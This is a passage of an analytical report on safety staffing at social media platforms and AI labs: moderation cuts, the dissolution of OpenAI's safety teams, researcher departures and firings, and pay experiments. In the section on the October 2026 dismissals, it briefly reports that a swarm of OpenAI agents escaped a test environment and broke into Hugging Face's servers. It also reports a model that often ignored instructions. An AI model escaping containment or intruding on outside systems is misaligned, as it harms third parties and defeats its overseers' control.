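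| Type of comment | Before | After | Per 10,000 comments, before | Per 10,000 comments, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 8 | 14 |
| Targeted hate | 6,900 | 30,000 | 31 | 54 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 71 | 71 |
| All abusive comments | 24,000 | 78,000 | 109 | 139 |

The rates of threats and targeted hate rose by about two thirds, while the rate of bullying didn't change. The total amount of abuse the politicians received more than tripled, but much of that increase came from the larger number of comments. Meta had started recommending more political content at the same time, and the second period began with a new president taking office.

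The models' labels were about 79 percent accurate. The comparison is probably sound if this means that 79 percent of the flagged comments were abusive. The figure is unlikely to mean that the models mislabeled 21 percent of all comments, because they flagged only about 1 percent. Meta questioned the conclusions and said its own data showed that the prevalence of hate speech was stable throughout 2025.

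*New Report Finds Increase in Harmful Content on Meta Platforms* (2025), from the advocacy group UltraViolet, describes a survey of 7,000 users, primarily women and LGBTQ people. Without comparable answers from before January 2025, such a survey can show what people believe has changed, but not how much it has changed.

### Separating staff from everything else

Meta's experience shows that harm can rise when rules and software change, even without a large staff cut. Changes other than the staff cuts could also have increased harm on Twitter, where Musk reinstated banned accounts, dropped a policy on COVID-19 misinformation and later removed protections for transgender people from the hateful conduct rules. The 263 percent increase in transphobic posts was by far the largest in the 2025 study. If a shortage of moderators were the main cause, homophobic and racist posts would probably have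 increased by similar amounts. The difference suggests that political events and signals from the company also mattered.

The user base also changed. Hickey and colleagues cite research showing that many environmental activists became less active after the purchase and that other users moved to Mastodon, Threads and Bluesky. Such departures can raise the share of hateful posts even if moderation and the remaining users' behaviour stay the same. If 100 people post equally often and five of them post only hate, hate makes up 5 percent of posts. If 40 of the others leave, it makes up 8.3 percent. A rise in the number of hateful posts would need another explanation, such as new or returning users.

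The simulation by Tonneau and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much the loss of reviewers could have increased hate on Twitter. If reviewers prevented 24.5 percent of exposure to hate, dismissing all of them would have raised exposure by about a third. Twitter kept most of its moderators, so the loss of reviewers alone probably explains only a small part of the 49 percent increase in hateful posts. The simulation doesn't cover the much deeper cuts to engineers or the possibility that moderation deters people from posting hate.

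Some experimental evidence goes against such deterrence. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbourhoods. Filtering affected what people saw but not how they behaved. A permanent ban could have a stronger effect than a filter, and people on Nextdoor may behave differently from anonymous users of X.

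A better test would compare languages on the same platform. If a company dismissed half of its Spanish moderators but none of its German ones, the rules and the owner would stay the same. If harm then rose more in Spanish, that would be fairly good evidence that staffing had an effect, provided that hate had followed similar trends in both languages before the cut. Researchers would need moderator counts by language before and after the cut, but the European reports that provide them began only after the main layoffs. X has also closed the free access to its data that Hickey and colleagues relied on.

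### If the cuts made no difference

If such a test found no effect, the simplest explanation would be that some of the dismissed staff had done little useful work. Companies had hired quickly under public pressure, and a team that exists to show concern may write policies that nobody enforces. Dismissing such a team would save money without hurting anyone, and the cut would not be evidence of underinvestment. Some enforcement also does harm. Meta removed legitimate posts by mistake, so doing less of that work was an improvement.

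Tonneau and colleagues' results support a different explanation, at least for hate speech, which is that Twitter's enforcement was already so weak that the cuts could not make it much worse. Their simulation suggests that posts in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese were effectively unmoderated at the staffing levels X reported. Removing a few more moderators for those languages would barely change what users saw, but adding enough of them could change it a great deal. A cut can therefore have no visible effect at a company that employs far too few people, as well as at one that employs too many.

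When harms are rare, a cut can also look successful for years even if its expected harm exceeds its savings. In the earlier hiring example, a firm that cut its protective staff from 69 to 35 would raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar incident from 2.5 to 5 percent. It would save $17 million a year but add about $25 million a year in expected harm. Yet there would be an 86 percent chance of no incident in the first three years.

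## Safety teams dissolved, reorganised and dismissed at AI labs, 2024–26

Social media platforms mostly shrank their safety teams through layoffs. The frontier labs were hiring fast throughout 2024–26, and their safety teams instead lost people when researchers resigned or when managers closed a team and moved its members elsewhere in the company. Most of the publicly documented cases are at OpenAI.

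### The Superalignment team and its computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a team to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led it with Jan Leike, the head of alignment. In its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI pledged to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over those four years.

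OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted ten months. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left within days of each other in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then told the remaining members, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them.

For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) interviewed six people familiar with the team, who all said it never received close to a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. Managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets, and its more ambitious ideas stalled. Five of the six said the problem got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman, and a staff revolt brought him back. The sixth said the team had been short of chips from the start.

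OpenAI never set a schedule for the pledge. One of Kahn's sources said it could have meant 5 percent a year, or 1 to 2 percent a year at first and most of the rest in the fourth year. At 5 percent a year, the team would have been due about 4 percent by the time it closed. According to Tech Brew, a New Yorker investigation reported that the team got 1 to 2 percent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. If both percentages refer to the same total, the team received at most half of what it would have been due at 5 percent a year.

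OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn. It could have argued that most of the four years were still to come, and that it had promised the computing power to the problem, which it expected many teams to work on, rather than to one team. The promise covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023, so even if kept, it would soon have been a small part of the total. If the company's computing power tripled every year, that fifth would equal about 7 percent of the total after one year and 2 percent after two.

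Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied to Leike that they wanted an approach to safety with more testing of models under development, less theoretical work on future ones, and "harmony of safety and capabilities".

### How many long-term safety researchers left

*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports the best-known estimate of the losses, from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who quit OpenAI in April 2024. He said that about 30 people had been working on the long-term safety of very capable AI, and that about 16 were left by August. Those who left included John Schulman, another co-founder. Kokotajlo said the departures were uncoordinated, with "people sort of individually giving up" as OpenAI turned towards products. He also said that staff found it harder to publish research on the risks because the communications and lobbying departments had more say over it.

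This estimate comes from one critical former employee, Kokotajlo, who could not speak for everyone who left, and it doesn't seem to include anyone OpenAI hired in the meantime. The reasons people gave publicly for leaving are also unreliable, because until May 2024 OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back the vested shares of former employees who criticised it. Employees with a lot of money in OpenAI shares therefore had a strong reason to leave quietly. Altman said that he hadn't known about this provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

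Some prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, considered fears about very capable AI overblown. A company that agreed with them could lose interest in long-term safety research and still care just as much about preventing fraud and malware. OpenAI said it was proud of its record of providing "the most capable and safest AI systems".

### Later reorganisations at OpenAI

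Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on "AGI readiness" (how prepared the company and the world were for artificial general intelligence), left in October 2024, and OpenAI closed the team. Part of the team's work went to the new chief economist, and Brundage did not specify where the other staff were going, according to Fortune (2024).

OpenAI created a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam a month before Brundage left. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the team's seven employees moved to other teams in early 2026 and that Achiam became "chief futurist". Platformer describes the team's job as promoting OpenAI's mission, that AGI should benefit everyone. Ropek (2026), in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, quotes a company description that sounds more like safety research, about keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned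 with human values". If Platformer's description is more accurate, OpenAI lost little technical work when it closed the team.

The largest change came in July 2026. Johannes Heidecke, who had run safety systems at OpenAI since 2024, told staff he was leaving after a reorganisation put the safety teams under Mia Glaese. Glaese, who had been vice-president of research and head of alignment, became vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams, replaced Heidecke on an interim basis. Achiam announced his departure the same week. Stan counts the reorganisation as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead.

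Later that month, according to the Financial Times, OpenAI also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI denies this, and a spokesperson told The Next Web that separate leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). The Financial Times had described much the same arrangement, so the dispute is mostly about whether those groups still count as a team.

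The leadership of Preparedness had already been unstable. By spring 2025 its head, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had stepped down to become what he called "an intern" on a team applying AI to healthcare, the newsletter Obsolete reported. OpenAI said it had moved all safety governance to a committee called the Safety Advisory Group. In February 2026, it hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic to run Preparedness. The committee's chair, Sandhini Agarwal, left OpenAI in July 2026. Scandinaro stayed after that month's changes, but with a narrower job studying AI systems that improve themselves.

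| OpenAI team | Closed | Members | Where the people or work went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | May 2024 | About 25 | Other research teams, some on similar projects |
| AGI Readiness | October 2024 | Unknown | Partly to the chief economist |
| Mission Alignment | Early 2026 | 7 | Other teams |
| Preparedness | July 2026, disputed by OpenAI | Unknown | Separate leaders for each kind of risk, under the head of safety |

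OpenAI appears to have dismissed nobody in these four reorganisations, so their relative cut, as defined earlier, is zero. But that measure doesn't count staff who transfer out of safety work. If ten of the 25 Superalignment researchers continued their projects elsewhere and 15 moved to product work, OpenAI would have lost 15 safety researchers, but the relative cut would still be zero.

Some of the work continued. Kokotajlo said that former Superalignment members had moved to teams where they could pursue similar projects, and OpenAI was still advertising for alignment researchers in November 2026. Nobody outside the company can tell how much time or computing power the former members kept for this work.

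### The dismissals of October 2026

OpenAI confirmed on 1 October 2026 that it had "parted ways" with three people, whom the Wall Street Journal identified as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of an incident that came to light in July, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the independent evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

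OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three fired researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to the Associated Press report in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It also told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics.

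All three dispute this, and each describes a different reason for the dismissal:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the problem was the way he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
- Wang said that OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it.
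- Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

In a joint letter of 8 October, the dismissed staff denied leaking concerns about monitoring OpenAI's Astra model to The Information, a technology news site. They feared the company would use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access, and wrote that colleagues had become afraid to speak up.

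Some of the evidence favours OpenAI. On 10 September, Balesni put the chance of AI killing all humans at more than 10 percent. The next day, Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy to be allowed to say so. OpenAI kept both on for another three weeks, which suggests that it did not dismiss them for public criticism alone.

But the company's tolerance of social media posts doesn't settle the argument about METR. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, says the alleged violations included work with an outside evaluator. When OpenAI spoke to Forlini a week later, it did not link the dismissals to METR. To judge between the two accounts, an outsider would need to know what the three employees shared and how OpenAI treats others who break the same rules, but OpenAI has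 published neither.

If the researchers are right, the case shows a conflict that pre-training engineers rarely face. A safety employee who helps an auditor may prevent harm, but also gives outsiders information that could lead to lawsuits, fines or lost customers. A firm can therefore want its staff to find problems but not to discuss them with outsiders. Three dismissals among about 200 safety staff would then be weak evidence that OpenAI wants less safety work in general, but stronger evidence that it places little value on outside scrutiny.

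### Moves at the other labs

Several of the people who left OpenAI joined Anthropic, including Leike and Schulman in 2024. Schulman had led alignment work at OpenAI. Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic in 2021, reportedly because they thought OpenAI was scaling up its technology without enough safeguards.

Engineers in general were also moving to Anthropic. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, cites data from the venture capital firm SignalFire, according to which OpenAI engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as Anthropic engineers were to leave for OpenAI. For Google DeepMind, the ratio was almost 11 to 1. Anthropic's attention to safety seems to have attracted some of these engineers, but the company also had a popular product and a reputation for giving researchers autonomy.

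When a safety researcher moves from OpenAI to Anthropic, neither the number of safety researchers in the industry nor the total demand for them falls. The researcher may get more done if Anthropic provides more computing power. But their work at Anthropic makes OpenAI's models safer only if the results are public and OpenAI uses them.

Anthropic has also lost safety-minded staff. Jacob Coxon, a researcher formerly at OpenAI, resigned in September 2026 and accused the leading labs of endangering people's lives by racing to build more powerful models. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that several colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly supported him. His resignation is some evidence against the view that safety researchers simply prefer Anthropic, though one departure is little indication of how many others want to leave.

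Google DeepMind reportedly holds some researchers to non-compete clauses that bar them from working for a rival for six to twelve months after they leave, while still paying their salary. This gives unhappy safety researchers more reason to stay or keep quiet, so having fewer public departures than OpenAI doesn't necessarily mean that DeepMind's researchers are more satisfied. Meta was better known for recruiting, and hired at least seven researchers from OpenAI in 2025. By Olson's count, xAI had only two or three people working on safety.

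### Safety departures and ordinary turnover

People leave AI labs all the time, so a list of departing safety researchers has the same weakness as a list of dismissed moderators. SignalFire's data offer a rough comparison. Among employees hired over the previous two years, the share still at the company in 2025 was:

| Company | Recent hires who stayed |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% |
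| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta | 64% |

OpenAI had therefore lost a third of its recent hires. If it hired them evenly over the two years and they left at a constant rate, about a quarter of any group would have left within eight months. At that rate, Kokotajlo's group of 30 would have lost seven or eight people between January and August 2024, but it lost about 14.

Long-term safety staff probably did leave OpenAI unusually fast in 2024, although the comparison is rough. If people decided independently whether to leave, a loss that large would happen by chance only about once in a hundred times. But their decisions were almost certainly linked, because the group's leaders left and OpenAI closed its main team during those months. The general departure rate is also uncertain. If OpenAI did most of its hiring late in the two years, its recruits had less time to leave, so the true rate was higher and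 the gap smaller. SignalFire's figures also cover recent hires in every kind of job, while some of the safety researchers had been at OpenAI for years.

The comparison looks different for 2026, when safety leaders were losing or leaving their jobs at the same time as many other OpenAI leaders. Heidecke, Achiam, Agarwal and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, all left or announced their departure within about five weeks. So did the second-in-command, Fidji Simo, the former chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, and the chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser. Business Insider counted twelve executives who had left OpenAI that year by August. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) attributes the changes mainly to strategy before a planned sale of shares, and quotes a source who called them an overdue clearing-out of weak leaders, though Simo left for health reasons.

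Whether a company fills the empty post is a better sign of how much it values the work. OpenAI immediately replaced Dresser with Dali Rajic, the president of a cybersecurity company. It replaced Heidecke internally with Jain, whom its spokesperson was calling "our head of safety" by mid-August, without the word "interim". Bakalar, who had stayed less than a year, was OpenAI's only dedicated ethicist, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*. Unless OpenAI hires another, it will have no specialist in that work.

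Retention offers would be more revealing still. OpenAI reportedly offered staff retention bonuses of more than $2 million, plus at least $20 million in extra shares, to keep them from joining Sutskever's new company. If it offered Leike's team much less, that would be direct evidence that it valued them less than other researchers. Neither side has disclosed any offers to the team.

Money may not have been enough to keep safety staff at OpenAI. Altman explained the departures to The New Yorker by saying that his "vibes" didn't suit much of "this traditional A.I.-safety stuff", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. Someone who took a safety job for moral reasons will want more pay to stay at a company they have come to distrust, or will leave whatever the pay. The departures then reflect a fall in the number of people willing to work for OpenAI,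 caused partly by the company's own decisions, such as refusing chips to the Superalignment team.

The same scarcity gives those who remain some power. Curi reports that leading researchers at OpenAI helped push the company towards accepting regulation, and that Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some of them had criticised. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI companies must put safety first to keep their best researchers. Many of these researchers don't work on safety teams, so a lab may fund safety measures partly to avoid losing its capabilities staff, and it would still have that reason after closing a particular safety team.

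### Separate or embedded

OpenAI argues that moving safety into research gives safety staff more influence. *OpenAI’s Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026) quotes a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them after shorter intervals, which made safety harder to coordinate. In a statement, Chen said integration would give safety "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches.

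The argument for embedding safety researchers in development teams is stronger than critics may think. A separate team often sees a model only when it is nearly finished and the launch date is fixed, while an embedded researcher can object to the training data or the design months earlier. The Next Web adds that a central risk team can become a place where a company files warnings without acting on them. An embedded team may also find it easier to get computing power, which the Superalignment team had to request from managers with other priorities. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, also saw merit in the 2024 merger, but thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority.

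Their doubts are mainly about who decides when safety and speed conflict. Under the new structure, safety staff answer to someone who is also responsible for research. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts trouble here, because they argue that work that is easy to measure, such as shipping a model, should be kept in a different job from work that is hard to measure. Glaese's background in alignment may soften the conflict, but a successor might not share that background. Splitting Preparedness by subject also leaves fewer people responsible for the work as a whole, although all three leaders report to Jain.

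Suppose a new model has 100 serious flaws. A separate team sees it late and finds 40, but can block the release until engineers have fixed them all. An embedded team finds 70, but its manager also has to meet the launch date and can leave some unfixed. Embedding gives better protection only if the manager has more than 40 of the 70 fixed, or 57 percent. The better structure therefore depends on how many more flaws the embedded team finds and what share of its findings the manager has fixed.

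OpenAI's record in 2026 gives some evidence on both structures. The Hugging Face break-in went unnoticed for months while the company still had a separate Preparedness team, so having one did not guarantee prompt detection. In September, after the reorganisation, OpenAI cancelled the release of its Astra 6.1 model because it was unreliable and often ignored instructions. Customers would have disliked those faults too, so the company also had a commercial reason to cancel.

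A more telling decision came in early August, when OpenAI slowed its next model after finding that the model's hacking abilities had reached a level the company classed as critical. Most of the possible victims would have been outside the company, and some customers would presumably have paid for those abilities. But OpenAI did so only weeks after the Hugging Face break-in became public, while members of Congress were demanding answers and a British regulator was monitoring the problem. Its managers may be less willing to delay a model without that outside scrutiny.

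## What workers will accept: experiments and surveys

Pay at a lab depends on what workers will accept as well as on what the lab wants. If enough people want to do safety work for moral reasons, a lab can pay them less than capabilities staff even if it values their work equally. If some researchers object to making models more powerful, the lab may have to pay extra for capabilities work. Either difference would be a compensating differential. The idea goes back to Adam Smith, who attributed the "exorbitant rewards" of 18th-century opera singers partly to the disrepute of performing for money.

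### Equal demand, unequal pay

Suppose 100 researchers could do either safety or capabilities work. All would do capabilities work for $400,000 a year, and 80 would want the same pay for safety work. The other 20 care about safety and would do safety work for $300,000. The lab values the two jobs equally, and for each job it would hire 10 people at $500,000, 15 at $400,000 or 20 at $300,000.

The lab hires 15 capabilities researchers at $400,000, because nobody will do that work for less. It can fill its safety team at $300,000, and at that salary it wants 20 people. Safety researchers therefore earn 25 percent less, although the lab's demand for both groups is the same. The larger safety team suggests to an outsider that weaker demand didn't cause the pay gap, because weaker demand would normally have made that team smaller.

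The discount lasts only while the 20 enthusiasts can fill the team. If the lab's demand for both jobs doubles, it would hire 40 safety researchers at $300,000 or 30 at $400,000. Only 20 people will work for the lower salary, so the lab must offer $400,000 to hire ten more. If it pays everyone in the same job the same salary, the pay gap disappears, even though a fifth of the applicants would have accepted less.

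The same logic applies to objections to capabilities work. If 20 of the 100 refused to do it at any salary, the lab could still hire its 15 people from the other 80 without paying more. It would have to pay a premium only if it needed more people than the number who don't mind the work.

### Pay for work people object to

Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, tested whether employers pay more for work that people consider immoral. In their model, a worker accepts a job if:

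wage − cost of effort − (aversion to immoral work × perceived immorality of the job) ≥ value of the best alternative

They first asked students and a broadly representative sample of Swiss residents to rate how immoral various industries were, then compared the ratings with wages from the Swiss labour force survey for 2010 to 2016. Weapons manufacturing, tobacco wholesaling and consumer credit were among the industries they expected people to condemn. Industries rated one standard deviation more immoral paid 7 to 15 percent more, after adjusting for workers' age, experience and managerial duties, industry size and other factors.

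If researchers found capabilities work one standard deviation more objectionable than safety work, a premium of that size could explain most of the 17 percent gap between pre-training and alignment pay at Anthropic in January 2026, but not the 41 percent gap that spring. But nobody has measured how objectionable they find it, and industries with bad reputations may also pay more for reasons unrelated to morality.

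To isolate the moral element, Schneider and colleagues set up laboratory labour markets with 240 participants in groups of six. Each participant could earn money by advising a "client", who would then choose one of ten options. Nine of the options each paid the client a franc (about a dollar) and funded malaria treatment for a child. The tenth paid nothing and took a treatment away. The job in some groups was to recommend a good option, while in the others it was to recommend the bad one and claim that it would save the most children.

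Wages for honest advice settled near 2.90 francs, and wages for harmful advice were on average 2.58 francs higher. The gap grew over 15 rounds, although participants who refused the harmful job could see that it paid others well. Participants who had told the truth in an earlier game that rewarded lying sought the harmful job 62 percent of the time, compared with 91 percent for those who had lied.

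The size of this premium is a poor guide to pay elsewhere. Each group had six jobs for six people, so filling a job that someone refused meant paying another worker to do a second one, which cost that worker more than twice as much as the first. A lab with thousands of applicants can lose many objectors before it has to raise its offer.

A second experiment, with 354 participants, is closer to the choice of someone considering joining an AI lab to make it safer. The harmful job involved spreading a false statement about gun deaths among children and moving money from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby. Computer-simulated workers filled any job that people turned down, so refusing the job did not prevent the harm. People who took the job could pay 0.20 francs to move less money, which the simulated workers never did, so anyone who cared only about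 results had a good reason to take it.

The honest participants sought the harmful job in 79 percent of rounds, compared with 97 percent for the others, and asked for 1.98 francs on average rather than 1.13. In the last five rounds, the harmful job paid 59 percent more than a mirror-image job that involved telling the truth and moving money to the charity. One participant preferred to leave and forgo the earnings, despite knowing that this wouldn't change the donations.

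If AI researchers behave similarly, some of those most worried about AI will refuse even a safety job at a lab they consider reckless. The lab might then have to pay its safety staff a premium or hire people who worry less, though the safety work wouldn't necessarily suffer. In the experiment, people hired for the harmful job paid to reduce the damage 34 percent of the time, while those in the beneficial job paid to do extra good 17 percent of the time. Schneider and colleagues hadn't expected this, and suggest that higher wages may have made people more willing to bear the cost.

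The beneficial job paid no less than a neutral one, which is evidence against the idea that people will accept less pay for work that does good, at least among Zurich students earning a few francs a round. This suggests that any moral pay gap at the labs may come mainly from extra pay for work people dislike. Outsiders couldn't tell from the gap alone whether labs were paying extra for capabilities work or saving money on safety staff.

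### Responsible employers and interesting science

Field experiments on responsible employers have found more willingness to give up pay. Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, advertised a one-minute image-reading job on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks. Some of the 434 workers first read about the employer's gifts to charity, and all then stated the lowest payment they would accept, up to 30 cents. A random draw set the actual payment, so overstating the minimum could lose them the job but couldn't raise their pay. Those who had read the message asked for 14.0 cents on average, compared with 15.8 cents for the rest, a difference of 11 percent that was only marginally significant.

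The best workers reacted most to the message. People with a perfect record asked for about 7 cents more than others without the message, but less than a cent more with it.

Burbano's second experiment involved larger sums. A real start-up advertised data-entry jobs on Elance, a site for freelancers, and told a random half of the applicants that it wanted to have a positive impact on the community and the environment. They bid $73 on average, 44 percent less than the others' $131. But there were only 79 bidders, and a few very high bids from the others widened the gap. Excluding extreme bids and adjusting for differences between the workers reduced the gap to around $30. The message also promised excellent service to customers, which may have made the company look more professional.

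These discounts may have more to do with trust in the employer than with morality. On Mechanical Turk, workers who took the charitable giving as a sign that the employer was trustworthy asked for about 3 cents less than those who didn't. Workers who said it made them feel good didn't ask for significantly less once Burbano controlled for their other views. An online worker who fears not being paid has a selfish reason to prefer an honest employer. This could also explain why the Zurich students, who had no such worry, gave no discount for beneficial work.

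The freelancers' tasks were the same whatever message they read, so the experiments measure the appeal of the employer more than the appeal of the job. A reputation for safety could let an AI lab pay salespeople and pre-training engineers less, as well as alignment researchers. That would not create a pay gap between teams, but it would give the lab a financial reason to employ a safety team. If its reputation let Anthropic pay staff 1 percent less than it otherwise would, it saved about $32 million in the first half of 2026, enough to cover six months' salary for roughly 150 alignment researchers at the midpoint of the range it advertised in March.

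A reputation can also change who applies. For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (Hedblom, Hickman and List, 2019), the researchers founded a real data-entry company and advertised jobs in 12 American cities on the classified-ads site Craigslist. They randomly offered each of more than 1,100 respondents either $11 or $15 an hour. Half of the offers at each wage included four extra sentences explaining that some clients were charities and that the company charged them only its costs. These sentences raised applications by 24 percent. Offering $15 instead of $11, a 36 percent increase in pay, raised applications by 32 percent.

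The company then hired some of the applicants for ten days. Those who had read the four sentences before applying worked faster and more accurately, and Hedblom and colleagues estimated that each unit of their work cost about 25 percent less to produce. Low pay for a job with a purpose therefore doesn't show that the people who take it are less able. But these workers were rating photographs of streets for at most $15 an hour, and an alignment researcher who accepts $50,000 a year less gives up more than most of them could have earned in a year at that rate.

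The closest evidence on highly trained researchers comes from biology. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), Stern studied biologists finishing postdoctoral work. Many had several job offers at once, so he could compare what different employers would pay the same person. Jobs that let people take part in science, for example by publishing, paid less. Sanders and Schneier also cite lower pay, by roughly 20 percent, for industry jobs that allow publication.

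The discount showed up only in comparisons of offers to the same person. Suppose a strong biologist is offered $100,000 by a secretive company and $80,000 by one that lets its staff publish, while a weaker biologist is offered $70,000 and $56,000. If the stronger biologist takes the job with publishing and the weaker one takes the secretive job, the job with publishing appears to pay $10,000 more, even though each of them would have to give up a fifth of their salary to publish. Average pay for safety and capabilities jobs can mislead in the same way if the two kinds of job attract people of different ability.

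Differences between employers can also hide a pay discount. *Pay and Beyond* (Castaneda, Bone and Stephany, 2026) analysed about ten million American job advertisements from 2018 to 2025. Before generative AI spread in late 2022, smaller firms tended to offer lower wages with better benefits, but since then employers of all sizes have increasingly offered high pay and good benefits together. The study covers benefits such as remote work and parental leave, and a job's moral appeal may work differently. Still, a rich lab can offer both meaningful work and a high salary, so high pay for safety researchers doesn't rule out that they gave up some pay. A better test would apply Stern's method to researchers with offers from both a safety team and a capabilities team, but no such data seem to be public.

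### What AI researchers want

Most AI researchers would like to see more safety research. In a 2023 survey by the research group AI Impacts, about 70 percent thought it should have a higher priority, according to DailyAI. The share was 69 percent in 2022, up from 49 percent in 2016, according to *2022 AI expert survey results*. AI Impacts ran another round in 2024 but had not published the results when it wrote its *FAQ*.

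These answers are about what society should do, and a researcher can want more safety research while still preferring to build models. None of these surveys seems to have asked how many capabilities researchers would change jobs, or how large a pay cut they would accept. The closest substitute is a questionnaire that Schneider and colleagues gave to participants before their first experiment. Participants who later lied for money had said they were more willing to work for companies and industries that other people considered immoral. But their answers had no consequences for them, and the questionnaire asked about Swiss employers and industries in general.

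There is little newer data on people in the field. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI professionals, of whom about 9 percent were safety researchers and 16 percent worked in industry. Most of the safety researchers wanted artificial general intelligence "eventually, but not soon". Views in industry were more mixed, and apparently about a third favoured rapid development. If that is typical, many people who build AI for a living would prefer a slower pace but still accept current salaries to do the work. Their pay may include a premium that compensates for their doubts, or the doubts may be too weak to affect their choice of job. The survey had fewer than 20 respondents from industry, which is too few to show which explanation is right.

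### How many people apply

The figures are better for people trying to enter the field. MATS, a fellowship that pairs aspiring safety researchers with experienced mentors, received 2,203 applications for summer 2026 and made 126 offers, or about one for every 17 applicants. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* also breaks the numbers down by research track. Applicants could choose several tracks, so the track counts overlap.

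| Track | Applicants | Offers | Applicants per offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical research | 1,683 | 107 | 16 |
| Theory | 687 | 36 | 19 |
| Technical governance | 373 | 20 | 19 |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 17 | 26 |
| Computing infrastructure | 277 | 6 | 46 |

Seventeen applicants per offer suggests a large surplus of people who want to do this work, but the surplus looks much smaller at the later stages. Mentors reviewed only 804 applicants and ranked 189 as people they might take, or 1.5 for each offer. The others weren't necessarily unable to do the work, since MATS had to shrink the pool to a size that mentors could handle, and a mentor with two places has little reason to rank ten people. But a lab can't use a large number of applicants to hold down salaries if it would hire only a few of them. *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked specialists to rank research priorities in AI reliability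 and security, describes a shortage of researchers with the necessary technical skills.

Fellows accept low pay at first. The MATS programme paid $15,000 plus housing for 12 weeks in summer 2026, according to its call for applications. That is equivalent to $65,000 a year, less than a fifth of the lowest salary Anthropic advertised for alignment science that March. Part of the difference may be a moral discount, but a fellowship is also training. Someone who hopes to earn $350,000 afterwards has a good financial reason to live on a stipend for three months, whatever they think of AI risk.

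The figures also don't show that safety work attracts more people than capabilities work. Labs don't usually publish how many people apply for either, and a capabilities job at the same salary might attract as many applicants.

The supply of new safety researchers is likely to grow. According to MATS, 80 percent of the fellows who finished before 2025 work directly in AI safety or security, though some would probably have done so anyway. In 2026, MATS moved to three fellowships a year. If each takes about 120 people and the same share stay in the field, the programme will produce nearly 290 safety researchers a year. That is almost half of the 600 technical safety researchers that a forum contributor estimated were working in 2025. Unless demand grows as quickly, pay for junior safety researchers could fall behind pay for capabilities work, even at a lab that values safety as much as before.

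## Whether hiring follows laws, lawsuits, incidents and customers

If a firm adds safety staff mainly when harm becomes expensive for it, its earlier staffing reflected its own costs rather than the harm to the public. New laws, lawsuits and scandals can change a firm's costs within weeks, so comparing hiring before and after them can help test whether this happens.

Hiring after an incident is hard to interpret because the firm also learns from the incident how dangerous its product is. In the earlier hiring example, a firm that pays for half the damage employs 35 protective staff, and it hires about 35 more if a court makes it pay for all the damage. A firm that already pays for all the damage employs 69, and it also hires about 35 more if it learns that an incident is twice as likely as it thought. Outsiders would see the same growth at both firms, although only the first had been ignoring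 harm to others. New laws make it easier to distinguish the two explanations than incidents do, because a fine raises a firm's costs without giving it new information about its product.

### Facebook after 2016 and the German law

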